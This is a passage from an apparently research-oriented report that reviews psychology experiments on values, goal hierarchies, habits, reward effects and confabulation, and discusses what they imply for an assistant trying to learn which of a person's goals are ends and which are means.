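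Schwartz found no sign of the split between terminal and instrumental values when he used a new survey. Its 56 values are in two lists, 30 phrased as nouns in the terminal style and 26 as adjectives in the instrumental style. People rate each value from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating each list, they pick out and rate their most and least important values on it, which anchors their use of the scale. Schwartz first reported results from 20 countries, in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) covered 25,863 people in 44 countries. Their answers grouped by motive, into ten types such as achievement, benevolence and security, rather than by the terminal-instrumental split.

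Schwartz's explanation is that people had used the rating scale differently on the two lists. A little algebra shows how that could produce the earlier result. Suppose that person $p$ rates value $i$, on list $L$, as

$$x_{pi} = v_{pi} + s_{pL}$$

where $v_{pi}$ is how much the value matters to that person and $s_{pL}$ is how generous the person is with high ratings on that list. If generosity is unrelated to the values themselves, then for two values $i$ and $j$ on the same list

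$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \operatorname{Cov}(v_i, v_j) + \operatorname{Var}(s_L)$$

For two values on different lists, the last term is the covariance between a person's generosity on one list and their generosity on the other. This covariance will usually be smaller if people become stricter or more lenient between lists. Values on the same list then end up closer together on the map, even if nobody thinks of them as alike.

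This is plausible, but the new survey also changed many of the values, so anchoring may not fully explain the different result. A cleaner test would give everyone the same list but include the anchoring step for only some of them. Schwartz also cites a more direct comparison by Weishut, who in 1989 had 166 Israeli teachers rate 89 values, including 16 that appeared in both phrasings. The teachers rated the two versions almost identically, and their positions on the map were almost the same.

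Schwartz also had a conceptual objection: people can treat any terminal value as a means to another, as Rokeach had recognised, and any instrumental value as an end. Someone who ranks "helpful" highly, for example, presumably sees helpfulness as a state worth bringing about. Schwartz therefore dropped the distinction and redefined values simply as goals.

That was a good reason to give up Rokeach's lists, but it doesn't show that people fail to distinguish ends from means. Among Weishut's teachers, changing an adjective to a noun made little difference, but no one in these surveys said what they wanted each value for. Two people can both give health a 6, one because she wants to be healthy for its own sake and the other because he can't work when he is ill. Correlations are also a poor guide to which values are means and which are ends, because anyone who cares about an end has a reason to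 care about the means to it, so the two may well appear close together on the map.

Most of the 56 values had similar neighbours on the map across countries, but Schwartz names "healthy", self-respect and detachment among the few whose meaning seemed to vary. For "healthy", this could be because people want health for different reasons or because they understand the word differently.

A fixed list can also leave out an end. De Wet and colleagues compared Rokeach's survey with a 21-item version of Schwartz's, using 453 students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa, and found that the 21-item version did not cover six of Rokeach's values. They expect the 56-item version would cover them.

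### Levels of control

The surveys treat values as items on a list, but other psychologists have tried to describe how one goal governs another. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier compare a person pursuing a goal to a thermostat, which measures the gap between the present state and a target and acts to reduce it. In their theory, many such loops sit one above another, and each higher loop sets the targets of the loops below. The highest loops are about what kind of person to be, the middle ones are about what to do, and the lowest are about how to move. For example, Alice wants to be someone who looks after herself, so she decides to cook vegetables, which requires her to guide a knife through a carrot.

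Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) explain in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* that higher goals are broader and steer more of a person's behaviour. *Aiming at a Moving Target*, a 2017 review of research on conflicts between goals, puts general values such as security and self-direction at the top of the goal hierarchy. It points out that people never finish achieving these values but use them as guidelines for setting other goals.

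The levels of this hierarchy measure how abstract a goal is and how much it controls, so the goals at the top are not necessarily a person's terminal values. Being rich, for example, is an abstract goal that most people hold as a means. A thirsty person's wish for a drink is concrete and may still be close to an end. Talevich and colleagues separate goals from motives for a similar reason. Crossing a room can be a goal, as a step in a plan, even if it has little or no appeal of its own.

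The links between levels of a goal hierarchy differ in kind. Cutting a carrot is a means to making dinner, but holding a door open for someone is an instance of being polite. A theory that doesn't distinguish these links can't be used to tell which of them would no longer hold if the action's consequences changed.

### Why a network need not have a single top

*A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) treats motivation as cognitive, so that goals and means are connected ideas in a person's mind. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes this structure as an associative network. A means that serves several goals at once is called multifinal. Mouthwash, for example, may both prevent cavities and whiten teeth. Most goals also have several means, according to *Variety among Means* (Etkin, 2023).

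Suppose Alice eats vegetables both to stay healthy and to spend less on food. She also walks to work for her health. Good health lets her play with her children, and the money she saves pays for a holiday. The links upwards from eating vegetables therefore lead through health to playing with her children, and through savings to the holiday.

If a network has finitely many goals and its links never form a loop, following the links upwards must eventually stop, because the path can never reach the same goal twice. At least one goal therefore has nothing above it, and there may be several. If the links do form loops, as they did in the Dutch students' answers about motivation and performance, there may be no top goal.

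A goal's place in the network doesn't show whether it is an end, either. Alice may want health partly for its own sake, even though it also leads to higher goals. The links describe only the dynamics, and a learning system also needs the reward function.

Networks also make changes in behaviour harder to interpret. *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit*, a thesis from the University of Maryland, argues that people with several goals in mind look for means that serve all of them. The means they prefer can therefore depend on which other goals are active. If Alice switches from asparagus to lentils in the week her rent is due, she may have the same ends as before but be thinking more about money.

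People's reports about the links between means and goals are also unstable. People generally judge a means to be less effective for one goal when they connect it with a second, which goal-systems researchers call the dilution effect. For example, a mouthwash sold for both cavities and whitening seems worse at whitening than one sold only for whitening. In an experiment that Schumpe and colleagues describe, people listed things they could accomplish in a library, and some also listed two things they couldn't accomplish there. The second group rated a library visit as more useful.

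Schumpe and colleagues go further and argue that a means seems more effective if it harms some other goal. They asked 96 Americans with tattoos what they had wanted from getting one. Those who remembered more pain also thought the tattoo had served its purpose better (a correlation of 0.42). This alone is weak evidence, because a large tattoo hurts more than a small one and may also be better for showing off. In one of the experiments that followed, students read about a mouthwash that was labeled as either burning or not burning. They thought the burning version was more harmful, and the more harmful they thought a mouthwash was, the more effective they expected it to be.

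Alice's answer to a survey question about how much vegetables improve her health may depend on whether she has just been reminded that they are cheap, even if her beliefs about nutrition have not changed. Some goal-systems researchers think that a close enough link between a means and its end can make the means feel like the end. They call this means-ends fusion.

### Sorting goals by similarity

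In *A Hierarchical Taxonomy of Human Goals* (2001), Chulef, Read and Walsh collected 135 goals from earlier research and asked people to sort them into groups that belonged together. They then used cluster analysis to build a tree, first joining the goals that people most often put in the same group, then joining those groups into successively larger ones.

Talevich and colleagues repeated the exercise online with 161 motives, adding more things that people try to avoid. Their tree has three broad branches, which they call meaning, communion and agency. These divide into nine groups, including health, family, and financial and occupational success, and then into smaller ones.

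They chose similarity over importance because a goal's importance can help predict how much effort someone will likely put into it, but not how it relates to other goals. In an earlier study, Wicker and colleagues had grouped 56 motives by people's importance ratings, and motives with similar meanings didn't end up together.

Sorting goals by similarity, however, doesn't show which goals are means to others. People may put exercise and health in one pile because exercise leads to health, or just because both concern the body. The tree can also separate a means from its end. Someone who works overtime to pay for a daughter's education would probably put earning money with career goals and the daughter's education with family goals, so the two would be on separate branches. Higher levels of the tree are broader categories, roughly as fruit is a broader category than apples, so health's place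 above fitness doesn't mean that people pursue fitness for the sake of health.

Researchers can record a goal's content separately from its level in a hierarchy. Bateman, O'Neill and Kenworthy-U'Ren (2002), in *A hierarchical taxonomy of top managers' goals*, interviewed 75 company leaders in three countries and classified the 2,182 goals they mentioned in both ways. But with this method the researcher still has to decide the level. Asking people directly about each pair of Chulef, Read and Walsh's goals, in both directions, would take 135 × 134 = 18,090 questions, which helps explain why they used cards.

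### Trade-offs and double counting

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot (2014) studied how much of one thing people would give up for another, which rankings and piles don't measure. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that improved or worsened different aspects. From these choices they estimated how much a small improvement in each aspect was worth relative to the others. Aspects related to family, health, security, freedom, values, happiness and life satisfaction received high weights.

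Such weights could be used to build an index of how well someone's life is going. If $w_j$ is the level of aspect $j$ and $u_j$ is the worth of a small improvement in it, the change in well-being is approximately

$$\Delta U \approx \sum_j u_j \, \Delta w_j$$

The theory behind the index is about "fundamental" aspects, which people care about in themselves. If the list also includes means, and people weigh each one by everything it leads to, the sum counts the same benefit more than once.

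Suppose that a point of health is worth 1 to Alice in itself, a point of energy is worth 4, and each extra point of health gives her half a point of energy. One more point of health is then worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 to her. If she considers the extra energy when she chooses, health receives a weight of 3. When her health rises by one point and her energy by half a point, the index adds 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, which counts the energy twice.

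Longer chains make this worse. Suppose vegetables improve Alice's health, health gives her energy, and energy gives her time with her family, which is the only one of the four she wants for its own sake. Suppose also that each extra point of one adds a full point to the next. If all four are on the list and she weights each by what it leads to, the index counts the same family time four times. An assistant trying to raise the index would therefore serve far too many vegetables.

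Deleting the means from the list would solve the problem only if somebody already knew which items they were. Deleting health would also remove the 1 point that Alice gives it for its own sake. A better remedy is to tell people that everything else stays the same when they compare more health with more energy. But Alice then has to imagine becoming healthier without feeling more energetic, which is also the difficulty with applying the counterfactual test to health. If she can't, she will probably count some of the value of the extra energy as part of the value of health without noticing.

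Even when people answer trade-off questions perfectly, their answers measure only how much they value a little more of something. A person in excellent health may give further improvement a low weight and still want health for its own sake, so a low weight doesn't show that something is only a means.

### How asking why changes the answer

The same action has many correct descriptions. Someone locking a door is putting a key in a lock and also securing the house. In *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (1987), Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner based their theory of action identification on the fact that people usually have one of these descriptions in mind at a time. They argued that people tend to adopt the more general description when both are available, and switch to a more detailed one when the action goes badly. A practised cook thinks about feeding the family, while a beginner thinks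 about not burning the onions. If an interviewer asked both cooks what they were trying to do, their answers might differ because of their skill rather than their ends.

Asking people about a goal can move their thinking up or down the goal hierarchy. Freitas, Gollwitzer and Trope (2004), in *The influence of abstract and concrete mindsets on anticipating and guiding others' self-regulatory efforts*, had some people consider why they would maintain good physical health, then why they would want whatever they had answered, and so on. Others considered how they would maintain it, then how they would do that. The why questions moved people towards abstract thinking and the how questions towards concrete thinking, and this difference affected what they later expected of other people.

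The "why" exercise is nearly a laddering interview, so some of the abstractness at the top of a ladder may come from the questioning itself. After four whys, Alice might say she eats vegetables to be a good parent, though she would never have thought of that at the dinner table. She may well want to be a good parent, but it is doubtful that this is why she chose the vegetables.

The carry-over also affects checks of one method against another. If Alice fills in a values survey straight after a laddering interview, the interview may have made abstract values more prominent in her mind, and the survey and interview results could agree for that reason alone. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving her the survey first or on a different day.

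## Experiments on means that become ends

Interviews and surveys can measure Alice's ends only if those ends stay the same for long enough. Suppose she started eating vegetables for her health ten years ago and now looks forward to them. An interviewer who asked why she started would learn a reason that may no longer matter to her. Since the 1930s, psychologists have looked for means that turn into ends. They first looked at everyday examples, and later made an action's outcome less desirable and watched whether people or rats kept performing the action.

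### Functional autonomy

The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for the idea that people can come to want a means for its own sake. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. In one example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody praises it.

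Allport was arguing against theories that traced every adult motive back to a few instincts, so he only needed to show that the original motive had gone. An assistant also needs to know whether the banker now wants the sea for its own sake. He may miss it because it meant adventure and company, and he might happily find both elsewhere. The sea would then be a means to a different end. The counterfactual test is whether he would want the sea without anything it leads to now, but Allport's example removes only what it led to when he was young.

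Allport also cites experiments on rats. Some kept using a long route to food for a time after they had learned a shorter one. Others had an irritant put on their ears and were still cleaning them unusually often a month later, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. It is hard to believe that these rats kept cleaning their ears because they had come to value it.

William McDougall, a psychologist who traced motives to instincts, objected that if skills could turn into motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet adults rarely walk or get dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted most of this and revised his claim so that a skill acts as a motive only while someone is still perfecting it. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, while an adult usually walks to get somewhere. Art and science can hold someone's interest for life because nobody ever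 perfects them.

Allport's revised account conflicts with later theories of habit. Allport thought that practice eventually removes an action's own appeal, whereas in theories of habit, practice lets an action continue without its goal. If someone keeps doing a thoroughly practised action after the reward has gone, Allport's revised account gives no reason to call that action an end.

### Spoiling the reward

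In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that became the model for testing whether an animal acts for the sake of a reward. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure, called outcome devaluation, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing brings something unpleasant. It can only stop pressing by combining what it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants them.

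A simple formula shows what the test removes. Write the value of pressing as

$$Q = c + p\,u$$

where $c$ is what pressing is worth in itself, $p$ is the chance the rat expects of getting a pellet, and $u$ is what a pellet is worth to it. With invented numbers, if pressing is a slight effort ($c = -1$), half the presses pay ($p = 0.5$) and a pellet is worth 10, then pressing is worth 4. Once the pellets are spoiled, $u$ falls to 0 and pressing is worth −1, so a rat that works out the value afresh will stop.

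This is the counterfactual test carried out on behaviour instead of in the imagination. When Alice learns that vegetables do nothing for her health, $p$ falls to 0 and $u$ is unchanged. Devaluation lowers $u$ without changing $p$. In both cases the product disappears and only $c$ remains. Experimenters can also change the link itself, which is called contingency degradation. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding starts to prevent the reward.

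After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a spoiled food than for one they still want, but after long training they keep pressing. Adams reported in 1982 that rats cut back if they had earned 100 pellets before the pellets were devalued, but not if they had earned 500. The usual explanation is that the lever now triggers the press, whatever the rat thinks of the pellets. In reinforcement learning terms, the rat has stored the value of pressing and uses it without recalculating. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, call this model-free control. In model-based control, the agent works out values from its knowledge of what leads to what, which is slower but lets it adapt at once when something changes.

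Researchers call the persistent pressing a habit partly by definition. A rat that had come to enjoy pressing would also keep pressing, because $c$ would have risen above zero. Researchers could test for enjoyment by checking whether the rat learns a new action to reach the lever, which a reflex to the sight of the lever would not explain.

### Five attempts with people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of long training in an experiment with 31 people. De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce it in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, using several kinds of reward and punishment.

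| What people worked for | How it lost its worth | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | Experimenter disconnected the shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | Experimenter removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins worth points | A "stock market crash" made some coins costly | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
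| M&Ms and Fritos | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, a signal on one side of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and people could cancel the shock by pressing a foot pedal in time. After the experimenter disconnected one wrist, people pressed 74% less for that side and only 2% less for the other. In the noise experiment, they pressed 79% less for the ear without an earpiece and about as much as before for the other. Longer training did not reliably weaken people's response to the change in any of the five experiments.

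People still sometimes pressed for worthless outcomes, especially snacks they no longer wanted. This looks like habit, although thousands of extra presses did not strengthen it. Some presses may also have been precautions. In the shock experiment, people rated their confidence that the disconnected side was safe at about 85 out of 100 on average. If that means they saw a 15% chance of a shock, and avoiding one is worth ten times the effort of pressing, then pressing still has a net value of $-1 + 0.15 \times 10 = 0.5$.

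The evidence against an effect of training is moderate. In the coin and snack experiments, the data favoured a model without the effect by a factor of about four, but the shock and noise experiments hardly favoured either side. De Wit and colleagues mention several differences that might explain why their results didn't match Tricomi's. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy and perhaps stressful brain scanner. They also heard only on the first day that they needn't press for snacks they didn't want, while de Wit's participants heard it every day. Even three days may be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that it took 66 days on average, and up to 254 for some people.

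More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation doesn't detect the effect of long training in people either. But *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players trained more and earned more rewards, yet they were more likely to stop when the reward lost its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will mistake a sensible action for a habit if the outcome never really lost its value. For example, someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may still want a few for later.

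These failures are mostly good news for a system that learns preferences. Over an hour or a few days, healthy adults largely dropped a means once it stopped leading to anything they wanted, so the distinction between means and ends stayed stable long enough to measure. The experiments provide little evidence about changes over ten years, like the banker's or Alice's, because nobody in them practised for more than a few days.

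### Choosing goals by habit

Habits may govern which goals people pursue as well as how they move. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who seeks interviews every day. Because interviews were useful yesterday, the journalist pursues them today without reconsidering whether they are worthwhile, but still has to make a new plan to reach a president one day and a dissident the next.

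Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested this idea with a game. In the version that Kool and colleagues describe, players choose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, so a player who chooses action 1 is aiming for blue. Each of the four actions also has the same small chance of leading to a green state instead. Because a reward found there is no reason to prefer one action to another, a player who planned carefully would ignore it when choosing the next action.

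A player who chooses goals by habit would credit the reward to the goal they were pursuing at the time. With a learning rate $\alpha$ and a reward $r$, the stored value of aiming for blue changes by the rule

$$V_{\text{blue}} \leftarrow V_{\text{blue}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{blue}})$$

With a reward of 10 and an $\alpha$ of 0.25, a stored value of 4 rises to 5.5. The player should then be more likely to choose action 3 later, although action 3 had nothing to do with the reward. Players' choices supported this account. A habit of pressing one particular button can't explain the preference, because it carried over to a different action.

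This weakens an otherwise attractive test of whether someone wants a thing for its own sake, which is whether they keep finding new ways to get it when obstacles arise. The journalist might show just as much ingenuity in getting interviews for a story that doesn't need any.

*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) proposes a rival explanation for some behaviour that looks habitual, in which people plan which goal to pursue and then carry out a practised sequence of actions to reach it. Alice may plan to do her weekly shop and then put spinach in the basket only because it comes third on her usual round. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) reports two experiments that separated the explanations and found that people rely on both stored values and practised sequences in the same task.

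Rewards can also have a lasting effect without making people inflexible. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, had 86 people judge moving shapes by colour, form or direction, depending on a cue. Correct answers had an 85% chance of a reward under one rule and a 15% chance under the other two. After a break, the researchers told everyone there would be no more rewards. People were still better at the rule that had been rewarded most often, with 15% higher odds of a correct answer, but were no worse at switching to the other rules. Because the cue set the rule on every trial, the experiment measured how well people pursued a goal, not whether they wanted to pursue it.

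### Working for points

Money and loyalty points are pure means, so they make a good test of whether people can lose sight of an end. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) call such a token a medium, meaning something with no value in itself that people receive for their effort and can trade for what they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises an experiment in which one group of students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Another group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven, and knew that 50 to 99 points would buy the vanilla and 100 points the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

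The points did not change what the work led to. Spiller and Ariely (2018), who studied how people value such tokens, state that a medium is worth only as much as the best thing it can buy. The students should have followed this rule. To someone who prefers vanilla, 100 points that buy pistachio are worth less than 60 that buy vanilla, even before counting the extra minute of work.

These choices don't show that the students wanted points for their own sake. Hsee and colleagues attribute such choices partly to an "illusion of advantage". It is hard to say how much better one flavour is than another, but 100 points is obviously more than 60. Points can also make diminishing returns on effort look steady, since each extra minute may earn the same number of points while each extra point buys less. The students would presumably have stopped working if the points had bought nothing, although the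 ice cream experiment didn't test this.

The mistake could still mislead a learning system. If it watched only the students who earned points, it would conclude that most of them would work an extra minute for pistachio. It would do better to watch people choose directly between the flavours. Anything Alice does while an app is counting her steps could mislead the system in the same way.

### Fusion, and what payment does to interest

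In 2018 Arie Kruglanski, Ayelet Fishbach, Kaitlin Woolley and colleagues used means-ends fusion, in which a means comes to feel like its end, to explain when people do an activity for its own sake. They proposed that fusion grows when the activity and the goal repeatedly occur together, when the activity serves no other goal, and when it achieves the goal immediately. If Alice feels fresher as soon as she has eaten a salad, she should come to enjoy salads more than someone who expects only a longer life from them. In experiments by Woolley and Fishbach, an earlier bonus made people more interested in a task than a later one did.

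Fusion and functional autonomy imply different outcomes when the link between means and end fails. If Alice enjoys salads because eating them feels inseparable from being healthy, her enjoyment should fade once she stops believing that they are healthy, whereas it should persist if it has become autonomous. In an interview before the link failed, she would probably express the same enthusiasm in either case.

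Rewards can also have the opposite effect, making people lose interest in something they used to do for its own sake, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci had 24 students solve puzzles in three sessions and paid half of them for each solution in the second session only. In each session he left the room for eight minutes while an observer secretly timed how long the students kept working on the puzzles, though they were free to read magazines instead. Between the first and third sessions, the average time fell from 248 to 199 seconds among the students he had paid and rose from 214 to 242 seconds among the others. With so few students, this difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

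Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a clearer test in 1973, with 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had drawn for a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 18% for those who had been surprised with one and 17% for those who had received nothing. The certificate didn't reduce drawing when it came as a surprise, so the first group seems to have lost interest because they had drawn in order to get it.

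Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm, except when people expect a tangible reward merely for doing a task. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 and found that tangible rewards reduced the time people freely spent on an activity by about a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by about as much. Cameron and Pierce replied that rewards often raise interest in dull tasks. The disagreement was therefore largely about which experiments to group together. Both sides found that rewards do harm when people expect a prize simply for taking part, which is how many apps reward their users.

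Allport reported the opposite result in industry, where workers kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew a bonus. The two results may be compatible, because the workers had to be at the bench anyway, while Deci's students were free to stop. Pace on a compulsory task may reflect habit, and what people do with eight free minutes is better evidence of what they want. The practical danger is that an assistant's incentive can change the end the assistant is trying to measure. If the assistant gave Alice points for eating vegetables she already enjoyed, she might enjoy them less.

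### Three readings of a means that persists

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the story of a professor who heads for the usual door of an office building out of habit, even though he knows it is closed for renovation. He doesn't love the door, since he turns towards another one when he notices his mistake. But someone watching from across the street would see the same behavior if he hadn't heard about the renovation, or if he liked that door and wanted to see it again.

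When a person keeps pursuing a means after its end has gone, the cause may be a new terminal value, a mistaken belief or a habit. In the formula for the value of an action, a new terminal value raises $c$, what the action is worth in itself. A mistaken belief leaves the person's estimate of $p$ or $u$ too high. With a habit, $c$, $p$ and $u$ may all be up to date, but the person acts on an old total. Behaviour alone can't in general separate what people want from the process that turns their wants into actions, so an experimenter has to change something and see what happens.

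| What the experimenter does | New terminal value | Habit | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces the person that the link has gone | Continues | Continues, at least for a while | Stops |
| Moves the person to an unfamiliar setting | Continues | Usually stops | Continues |
| Offers a substitute that would serve the old end | Declines it | May ignore it | Probably accepts it |

Devaluation experiments can rule out a mistaken belief if the researchers check what people believed, as de Wit and colleagues did. They can't by themselves distinguish a habit from a new terminal value, and changing the setting is more useful for that. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit made no difference in a meeting room. If they had valued eating popcorn for its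 own sake, they should have eaten more in the meeting room too. A new setting is less decisive for a habitual goal, because the journalist might well keep pursuing such a goal at another newspaper.

A learning system should respond differently to each explanation. If Alice now loves vegetables, it should raise their reward and keep serving them, whatever nutritionists find. If she believes an outdated claim about her health, the system should tell her, leave the reward for health unchanged, and expect her choices to change. If she buys them out of habit, it shouldn't count the purchases as evidence that she likes vegetables, but it needn't interfere, since a harmless habit saves her the trouble of deciding.

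The assistant could tell these possibilities apart with little trouble to Alice. After telling her about the new research, it could ask what she now believes and wait a few weeks. It could then watch what she orders in an unfamiliar restaurant, where she has no routine to follow and ice cream is on the menu. If she still orders vegetables, she probably likes them, unless she is choosing by price.

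## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

Asking Alice why she ordered the vegetables would be quicker than watching what she eats for weeks. But her answer helps only if the reason she gives is the one that made her order them, and a laddering interviewer assumes this at every step. If Alice confabulates, sincerely giving a reason that played no part, the interviewer will record a link that had no effect on her choice, and breaking that link would not change what she orders.

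A confabulated reason can still describe something the person wants. Suppose Alice ordered vegetables because the waiter recommended them, but later told a friend that she was looking after her health. She may care a great deal about her health and be wrong only about why she ordered vegetables. An assistant that believed her explanation would correctly learn that she values her health, but would wrongly expect her to turn down pie if the waiter recommended it.

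### Stockings, accents and spilled coffee

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known demonstration of confabulation, in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered when the researchers suggested it.

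The stocking experiment shows that people can miss an influence on their choice, which is different from being wrong about what they want. The shoppers presumably wanted good stockings, and nobody wanted a pair because it was on the right. In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that much of it relies on weak methods, and that position was the wrong thing to ask the shoppers about. If a shopper looks along the row from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse, she will end up with the pair on the right, and she can truthfully say that she didn't choose by position. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers might be choosing this way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics have misread the experiment, because they have not identified what introspection should be able to detect.

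Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is more troubling for laddering. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly, while his appearance, mannerisms and accent stayed essentially the same. Most who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating, so their liking for the teacher must have affected the ratings. Yet the students who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A laddering interviewer would have recorded the accent as a reason for the dislike, even though the dislike had affected how the students rated the accent.

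People also report influences that had no effect. In an experiment with 90 students, some watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, which an outsider could do equally well. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just be giving the usual reason people enjoy parties. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her on four qualities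 and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
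| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups made similar mistakes about the other qualities.

These correlations compare group averages across only five details. Each reader saw one version of the application, so the experiment couldn't show how the coffee had affected her in particular, and she may have known things about her own reactions that an average would hide. A later reanalysis of the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Their experiments therefore show that confabulation happens, but not how often in ordinary life.

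Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. An interviewer can use a version of this standard. If Alice says she eats vegetables for her health, her answer adds little, because a stranger would probably guess the same. If she says they remind her of her grandmother's garden, she is more likely to be drawing on something that only she knows.

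### Explaining choices they never made

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then gave their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants reported the swap on only 13% of these trials, and on most of the others they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". If someone's reason was a feature that only the rejected face had, it can't have produced the original choice.

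People can fail to notice swaps of their moral opinions as well as of faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a paper survey that secretly reversed some of the participants' answers about moral principles and current controversies. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. Later researchers used similar false feedback to shift people's political attitudes and voting intentions.

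The share of people who miss at least one change can make choice blindness look more common than it is. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers altered three questionnaire answers per person. Although 72% of people missed at least one alteration, 61% of the altered answers were corrected. Someone with a 61% chance of catching each change would still miss at least one of three about 77% of the time, since $1 - 0.61^3 \approx 0.77$. Detection also varies between experiments. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that 88 people caught 40.5% of 264 altered ratings, improving from 35% on the first alteration to 47% on the third. It also concludes that forgetting one's original answer is not enough to explain the effect. Some people may also register a change without mentioning it, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found signs of hidden detection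 in people's pupils and behaviour.

These experiments don't measure how often people confabulate when nobody is deceiving them. A person who trusts the survey sheet reasonably believes the answer on it is theirs and tries to explain it. But the experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence that the person made the choice for that reason, or even that they made the choice at all.

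This matters for laddering because each question builds on the previous answer. If an assistant wrongly recorded that Alice prefers rice to potatoes and asked her why, she might well give a reason, but her explanation wouldn't confirm the preference. She might even come to prefer rice, since false feedback about a choice can change what people later prefer.

### Jam and the effect of analysing a preference

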